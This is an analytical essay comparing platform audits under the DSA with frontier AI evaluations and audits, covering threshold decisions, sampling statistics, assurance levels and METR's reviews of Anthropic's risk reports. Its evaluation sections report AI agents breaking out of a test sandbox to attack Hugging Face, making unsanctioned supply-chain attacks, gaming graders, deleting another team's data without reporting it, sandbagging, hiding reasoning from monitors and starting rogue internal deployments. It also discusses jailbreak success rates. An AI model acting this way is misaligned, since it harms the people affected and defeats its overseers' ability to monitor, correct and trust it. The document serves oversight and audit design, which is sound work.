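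The large effects for promotions also need careful interpretation, because an account that likes beauty videos will receive more of them, and some will promote cosmetics. The results show that personalised recommendations bring commercial content to minors, but not that TikTok singles out promotions to show them. Comparing the promotions with the ordinary videos in the same feed would help test this. If 90% of the ordinary videos are also about beauty, TikTok is matching promotions to the account's interests no more closely than it matches other videos.

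Solarova and colleagues believe that their findings extend to other topics and places. Six accounts are weak evidence for that, however many videos they were shown, because all the videos shown to one account depend on the same early choices. The politics pair shows how far a single account can drift. An auditor would want dozens of accounts for each age and interest, in several countries, including older accounts with mixed interests.

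### What auditors and researchers may demand

An auditor could run a better version of this test than outside researchers can. Under the Commission's audit rules, the auditor's Article 37 right of access covers personal data, IT systems, testing environments, staff and subcontractors. Before the audit begins, the company must describe its internal controls, hand over its current and past measurements, and explain how its algorithms interact. It must also provide people to help the auditor run tests. An auditor of TikTok could therefore create test accounts and check in TikTok's records why each advertisement appeared.

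Researchers have narrower rights under Article 40. Those vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.

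A separate rule, Article 40(12), gives researchers access to data that is public on the platform, in real time where technically possible. It also covers researchers at non-profit organisations and does not require vetting by the regulator. The TikTok team relied on this rule to justify using bots, which may break TikTok's terms of service. That reading is debatable because a feed personalised for a fake 16-year-old is not obviously public data.

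In the first round, the auditors' stronger rights did not lead to stronger tests. EY wrote that Meta had placed no limits on its audit procedures, so a lack of cooperation does not explain this in Facebook's case. EY could have tested how Facebook's recommender treats different users, but the rules did not clearly require it to, and its report describes no such test.

The same could happen at an AI developer, where an auditor with full legal access to a model might still spend its time reading the developer's own test reports. If lawmakers want tests, they have to require them and specify how much testing is enough. For a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens, the rules could state how many requests the auditor must try, in which languages, and that the auditor must choose the requests without the developer's involvement. If the filter lets through one dangerous request in 1,000,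 an auditor who tries 385 typical requests will probably see no failure, and would need to try nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one.

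## How frontier models are evaluated and what an auditor can check

A frontier model has no record of use to sample before its release, so its developer has to create the situations it wants to observe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of abilities, tendencies and safeguards in separate sections, and a good result in one area is weak evidence of good results in the others.

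### From a threat to a release decision

OpenAI's assessment of how well GPT-6 Astra can hack shows the usual steps in an evaluation. The first is a threat model, which describes who could cause harm and what the AI would contribute. OpenAI's concern is that an attacker, or the model itself, could break into well-defended computer systems with little human effort.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

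The developer then chooses tasks. One set used to test Astra was ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method) in which a model writes code that uses software flaws to break in. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score. The score is limited evidence about the threshold, because ExploitBench uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. A perfect score also doesn't show how much further the model's ability goes.

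Astra might also have seen parts of a public benchmark during training, so OpenAI built an internal test from serious flaws that had only recently become public. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A real attacker may have good tools, make many attempts or find a way past the filters, so a test that allows one attempt with the filters on will understate the danger. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

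Hacking is fairly easy to score because an attack either works or fails, but comparing the score with the threshold is harder. Two unknown flaws are not "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether they and its other evidence pointed to the general ability the threshold describes. It concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The developer released the model with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Internally, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Before staff could use the model, the developer also required an evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intends.

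Biology is harder to test because testers have to rely on questions, computer tasks and harmless stand-ins for making a pathogen. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology problems, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

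That score leaves out questions the model refused. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 49 of the other 80 correctly, it scores 61%, although it answered only 49% of the full set correctly. This is a sensible way to measure ability, since an attacker may get past the refusals, but it does not show how much help an ordinary user would get.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High", the level below "Critical", for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assigns separate biological tests to the two levels, so an auditor can at least see which results belong to which conclusion.

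A model can answer questions better than experts and still be unable to replace them in a laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, addresses this distinction. Anthropic judged that the model met its first threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model did not meet the second, which is being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released Fable to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. An auditor would want to know what evidence would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model met the second threshold.

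### Tests of tendencies

Tests of a model's tendencies put it in situations where it could deceive, cheat or exceed its instructions, and count how often it does. Anthropic, for example, found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When Mythos 5.1 assessed the harm as low, it was more likely than those models to follow standing instructions to lie.

Such results depend heavily on the situations the tester picks, as two tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate. Both tests followed a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools). According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the agents escaped from an isolated hacking test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

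OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would mount supply-chain attacks without permission during a hacking exercise. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 when its hacking filters were off.

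The newer model therefore looks better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test and worse in the other. Both results may be right, because a model can respect limits in one kind of situation and ignore them in another. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a section on AISI's alignment tests, but a reader who saw only the 0% would think the problem had disappeared.

### Tests of safeguards

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why testers switch safeguards off one layer at a time. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, check what passes between user and model.

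In one of its tests, SecureBio asks models for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request with all its production safeguards on, but only 2.1% with the classifiers off. Earlier models had refused 100% under the same conditions. Testing only the complete system would not have revealed this weakness, which mattered because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

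SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers, and released the model on 17 November. A DSA audit covers a past period, so it cannot get a fault fixed before users encounter it.

The 100% figure applies only to SecureBio's own set of requests. The AI security company Gray Swan tests models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates a 2.9% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra.

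### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating agents

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. The company writes the tests, runs competing developers' models on them and publishes every result. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent meets the scoring criteria without doing the work as intended.

The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Faisal reports that one agent, assigned to free up shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table gives the average share of runs in which selected models cheated.

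| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true result may be close to the leader's, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Results for Google's models vary from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an auditor cannot assume that a finding about one model holds for another from the same company.

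In the DSA audits, each auditor chose its own tests, and the audits produced no table like this one. Gray Swan gives every model the same tasks and keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for this work itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The scores do not measure how often an agent will cheat on a customer's work. Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios, which are not a random sample of customers' requests, so 0.8% does not mean that an agent will cheat on one in every 125 jobs.

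Any such score also depends on detecting cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. In its work on cheating, AISI has an AI monitor read the full record of each run. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

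### Why a good score can mislead

Some tests do not measure the ability that the threshold describes. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the test's maximum and the people they try to influence are simulated.

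Both reasons are sound, but they also let Anthropic avoid concluding that its model had crossed a threshold. A developer that doubts its tests only when the results are unwelcome will rarely reach that conclusion. An auditor could check whether Anthropic had relied on the same test when earlier models scored low.

Test answers can also leak into training data, so that a model recalls them instead of reasoning them out. Unpublished material prevents this, but it is scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. If these were 21 yes-or-no questions, the margin of error could be about 21 percentage points either way. Outsiders also can't judge secret questions, so an auditor would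 need to see them.

Models sometimes use shortcuts to answer a question correctly without the knowledge it is meant to test. SecureBio's newer version of its virology test is harder to answer this way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably do not explain its result.

Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and the score doesn't show this. The product on sale may also be more capable than the version tested, for instance if it runs several copies of the model in parallel and combines their answers.

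A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It could behave well because it expects to be watched, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues cite concealed capabilities as one reason AI developers cannot rely entirely on the reactive methods of older industries.

A model's written reasoning can reveal such behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, describes agents that openly reason about how to fool the grader. But models may not always reason this openly. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, but it also found the model unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes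 the absence of observed sandbagging somewhat less reassuring.

### How much zero failures can prove

A result such as OpenAI's 0% for GPT-6 Astra means little without the number of trials behind it. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, and a tester runs *n* independent random trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

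(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure does appear, the upper limit on the rate rises to roughly 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

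The trials also have to be a random sample of the situations the claim covers. If a tester runs 25 scenarios 120 times each, and failure depends mainly on the scenario, the 3,000 runs amount to a sample of only 25 situations, and the upper limit is about 11%.

The bound no longer applies when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. Suppose one request in 10 million gets dangerous help from a model. A tester who tries 3,000 random requests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can adjust the wording, keep whatever nearly worked and try again. An attacker who finds a request that works may be able to use it repeatedly and share it. The 3,000 trials without a failure don't show how hard that request is to find.

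In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, success depended heavily on the attacker. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of AI models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 157,308 of the attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who made even 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Some participants probably tried much harder than others, as real attackers would.

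An auditor has no simple formula to replace the bound, but can report who attacked the model, how long they spent, what access they had and what they found. Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is a finding of this kind, and its value depends on how thoroughly people searched.

### Frequent harms and unprecedented ones

These limits support a broader objection to learning from platform audits. Platform harms are common and leave records, such as users' complaints and moderators' decisions, but the gravest AI risks have no such record. For a pandemic caused with a chatbot's help, for example, risk assessors have no base rate, the historical frequency from which they would normally start.

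The developer also has to judge these risks before any harm occurs. Stelling and colleagues point out that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and an irreversible global harm would leave little opportunity for that. On this view, experience with counting posts and complaints is irrelevant to frontier AI.

No auditor can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by sampling conversations. A year without one is also weak evidence that the safeguards work, because such a year would be likely whether the annual risk was 1% or one in a million.

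Many AI failures, however, are neither rare nor hidden. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive. A larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 unverified user reports, 121 of them rated severe. Neither collection gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

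A developer can use its own records to calculate how often a model behaves in unwanted ways. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions, or started other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company. An auditor could check this figure by reviewing a sample of those outputs, much as a platform auditor checks moderation records.

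Evaluators can also use common failures to help estimate the risk of catastrophic ones they have never seen. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents in hacking tests. But nobody has a reliable way to work out how much a small failure should change the estimated risk of a much larger one, and a disaster might come without warning signs.

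Platforms also have to consider rare events, which is why X overrode its multiplied scores for severe but improbable harms. Many faults in the first platform audits were unrelated to how often harm occurs. EY's acceptance of Meta's definitions, for example, would have weakened the result just as much if the harm had been rare. Similarly, an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised or left out an unwelcome result without knowing the probability of a pandemic. Experience from platform audits is therefore relevant to the evidence behind a release decision, although it cannot show that the decision was safe.

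### What an auditor could verify

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, though it also used outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether someone softened or withheld bad results. An auditor with access to the model and the developer's internal records could check much of this.

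An auditor could start by rerunning some of the tests. The auditor should choose which ones, because a developer would have reason to offer those that went well. Models do not give the same answer every time, so the scores will differ somewhat, and the auditor must check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Repeating the same method also repeats its mistakes, so the auditor should give the model better tools or more attempts on some tests. If a score rises from 30% to 60%, the original elicitation was too weak to support a finding that the model is below a threshold.

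An auditor can read the logs of individual runs to see what produced a score. A low score may come from a crashed tool, a time limit that stopped the model halfway, or refusals that the tester counted as wrong answers. A high score may come from cheating. An AI monitor can read the logs first, but the auditor should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

Outside researchers have had this kind of access before. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to understand what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers of an audit report need a similar statement, because they cannot see what a company has cut.

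To find unreported results, the auditor needs a complete list of the evaluations the developer started. It can check that list against computing records and payments to outside testers, then compare it with the published system card. Suppose a threshold is 50% and five runs of a test score 41%, 44%, 47%, 52% and 55%. The average, 47.8%, is below the threshold, but the highest score is above it. The developer could reasonably use either figure if it chose the rule beforehand and reported all five runs. The auditor should also ask for outside testers' unpublished findings, because developers can substantially influence what those testers examine and publish, as Brundage and colleagues note.

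The auditor also has to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer sells. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. An auditor can check such a claim with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. If the tested weights and the weights on the company's servers produce the same hash, they are almost certainly identical.

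An auditor has to compare the classifiers, standing instructions and settings for trusted customers as well as the weights, because versions with the same weights can have different safeguards. SecureBio describes its versions of GPT-6.2 Astra as sharing the same underlying model, yet with the classifiers off, one refused 2.1% of requests and another refused all of them. SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on 6 November, and OpenAI released the model 11 days later, so an auditor would also need to confirm that nothing important changed in between.

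## How far a finding can be trusted, and for how long

An auditor who has rerun a developer's tests still has to tell readers how much to trust the result. Financial auditors have standard terms for this, and the European Commission adopted one of them for DSA audits.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A company's annual accounts normally get reasonable assurance, which auditing standards describe as high but not absolute. The auditor inspects records, confirms balances with banks, recalculates figures and tests the company's controls. It then gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts present a fair picture.

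Half-yearly accounts often get only limited assurance. The auditor mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line. It then concludes only that it found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong, which a careless reader may take as confirmation that they are right.

Auditors use a simple formula to plan how much testing they need:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

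Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves something that is seriously wrong. Inherent risk is the chance that the problem arises, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it. Detection risk, the only one the auditor controls, is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a platform gets 5% of its cases wrong, and a 50% chance that its own checks miss this. To reduce audit risk to 5%, the auditor needs tests with at most a 12.5% chance of missing the problem (0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5)), which takes a random sample of 41 cases. If it accepts an audit risk of 20%, as it might for limited assurance, 14 cases are enough. With the 25 cases that EY typically checked, audit risk would be about 11%. Auditing standards don't fix these percentages, so two firms can both claim reasonable assurance after doing quite different amounts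 of work.

The Commission's audit rules require auditors to reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance. The first audits probably did not all meet that standard, because EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to vouch for the platforms' algorithms. This matters a great deal under Article 35, which requires effective safeguards, though hardly at all for a duty such as publishing a contact address. If a platform's main protection against self-harm content is a change to its recommender, an auditor who will not vouch for the recommender cannot be highly confident that the protection works.

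The auditors could answer that they need evidence only about the duty in question, just as a financial auditor can confirm a bank balance without vouching for the bank's software. That argument holds if they tested the relevant behaviour directly, but if they mostly read documents about an algorithm, their evidence is closer to what limited assurance requires.

Readers also need to know what the auditor was confident about. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that, on Articles 34 and 35, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a formal process, had linked its risks to safeguards and had the right paperwork. An auditor can have reasonable assurance on all three points and still know little about whether the risks fell.

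### Four assurance levels for frontier AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels depend heavily on how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of training logs. White-box access covers the full model, including its weights and internal computations.

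| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; some attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Possible already |
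| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and past incidents | Rerunning some of the developer's tests; longer attacks; confirming that the audited model is the one in use; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; tracking computing power to find undisclosed training; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
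| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several independent audit teams; checks on the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels also differ in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word, so it can find glaring faults but not a system the company never mentioned. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself and can catch sloppy work or selective reporting, but it still assumes nobody is deliberately deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took that standard from arms control and suggest it could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

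They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

The first DSA audits showed that deep access does not guarantee high assurance. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an auditor with a million documents may get no more done than one with none. He argued that auditors mainly need access to people who can explain which documents matter.

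### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* among the first audits at AAL-1. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

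The report considered nine routes to catastrophe. A model might, for example, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company, or distort decisions inside a government. Against all nine, Anthropic made the same three claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
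- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team began its review on 20 August. The team read the unredacted draft, a critique by another team at Anthropic, sample data from alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR had also previously measured the models' abilities itself.

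METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusions would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for reasoning about deception. Such penalties can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Anthropic first said that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have repeated a mistake that Anthropic didn't know it had made.

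METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low, but raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. Two of the significant issues concerned concealment. Opus 4 might have learned to hide bad goals, or to recognise tests, without reasoning about it in writing. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage on some of the nine routes. This matters because a model that is weak at complex tasks could still ruin a safety experiment if doing so is easy.

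None of this changed METR's overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. That reason is sensible, but it means the same gaps in the evidence would matter more for a more capable model.

METR also disclosed limits on what it could check. It had asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability, and they were among the few redacted details METR considered material to its assessment.

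Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication. METR reported that Anthropic made no changes and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. METR was also not allowed to publish the checklist answers, so readers have to trust its judgement of them. AAL-1 seems the right label, because METR took several of the underlying facts on Anthropic's word, though it questioned the reasoning harder than many auditors would.

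### The second level so far

No audit appears to have claimed AAL-2 yet, although METR's later work has come closer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about monitoring. This was broader than a review of one model, but the assessment window lasted only a month. METR also acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

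Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much assurance can vary even with the same reviewer and client. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

Sixteen days later METR published a review of another section, on AI that automates AI research. For this review, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

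This second review is the best candidate for AAL-2. METR calls it part of a "high-access assessment", which is not one of the four levels. Besides access, AAL-2 requires an auditor to reproduce some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the models it examined are the ones in use.

Access has continued to improve. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". That should make AAL-2 achievable, though later than the first half of 2026, when Brundage and colleagues expected it.

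An auditor with a staff account may see slightly better behaviour from a model than customers do. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Auditors with staff accounts should therefore repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

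The label "audit" will matter more as audits become common. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Krywko found no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. One company could commission a three-week review and another a nine-month investigation, and both could announce that they had passed an audit.

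### Abstraction errors

A high level of assurance about one model can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a true finding about one part as if it applied to the whole. An auditor might examine the best-behaved of a company's many models, or test settings that the company later changes. It might test several components that are safe separately but dangerous when an agent combines them. Or it might confirm that customers cannot break into a product, even though thieves could still copy the weights from a poorly guarded training system.

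A real example from AI is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development than the final version, which is what outside testers have usually worked on. A tester could correctly report that the finished model respects its limits, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI's models had posed no danger, because the harm came before there was a finished model to test.

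Readers can make the same mistake with platform audits. In early 2024, an auditor could have accurately reported that the daily time limit in the main TikTok app worked as described. That April, TikTok launched a second app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain, with a programme that paid people to watch videos. The finding about the time limit would still have been true, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it to judge how TikTok as a whole treats excessive use.

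An auditor cannot examine everything, especially in the few weeks of an AAL-1 review. But it can list what it left out and which assumptions a reader must accept before applying the finding to the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend doing this, and it adds almost no work to the audit.

### TikTok Lite and the duty to reassess

TikTok Lite users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission feared that this would be addictive, especially for children. It suspected that TikTok had skipped the risk assessment that the DSA requires before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks.

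The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2024) notes that the Commission reportedly gave TikTok only 24 hours to produce the assessment. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and in August the Commission made that promise binding.

The outcome came quickly by regulatory standards, but without a ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law, so companies learned little about what counts as a critical impact. A company could reasonably guess that paying users to watch is critical, but it would have less basis for judging a redesigned comment section.

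According to Albert, the first-round audits of AliExpress by KPMG, Booking.com by Deloitte and Google Search by EY all recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a feature before launch. None named a feature that the company should have assessed. To do that, the auditor would have needed its own view of what "critical" means. Even without one, it could have listed the year's main launches, asked how the company had classified each, and published the doubtful cases for the Commission to rule on.

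The UK's OSA sets a lower threshold, "significant" rather than "critical", and applies it to small providers as well as the largest. Before making "any significant change to any aspect" of its service's design or operation, a provider must carry out a further assessment that covers the effects of that change. Ofcom's guidance suggests asking, for example, whether the change affects a large share of users, affects children, or makes existing safeguards less effective. The provider still decides first whether a change is significant, and has an obvious reason to call it minor.

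Under both laws, a company can update its own assessment as its product changes, but DSA audits follow a yearly cycle. X's second-round audit covered the period to 30 June 2025, and the companies published that round in late November. Until the next round appeared a year later, the newest evidence in X's published audit was up to 17 months old. If X had launched a risky feature on 1 July 2025, it would have had to assess the feature's risks beforehand, but the public would have waited until late 2026 for an auditor's opinion on whether X had done so.

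### Releases, silent updates and internal use

An online service can change a lot in seventeen months, and a frontier developer's models can change much more. When METR published its first sabotage review, Opus 4 had already been available for five months. Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, needed another review, and METR (2026) assessed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold came out 16 weeks after the date it described. By then it could inform decisions about later models, but not those Anthropic had made in July.

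A new model has a name and a release date, but developers can also change an existing product without announcing it. They can rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter, give it new tools or send some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". For example, the two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared a name but behaved very differently with the classifiers off. The later version was safer, but an unannounced update could also make a model more dangerous.

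Platforms have this problem too, since their recommenders keep learning from new data. The bigger difference is the risk before release. A social network's unreleased feature can do little harm because the public is not using it yet, but an unreleased AI model may already be writing code, running experiments and operating inside the developer's own systems.

METR studied the four companies and concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them, but it expected that to change substantially within months and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

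The DSA and the OSA require reassessment before a change reaches the service. A frontier developer needs an earlier trigger, such as the day a more capable model first gets access to internal systems. METR covered a fixed period instead of relying on a trigger such as a release. This approach includes models that never go on sale, but leaves a gap between one period and the next.

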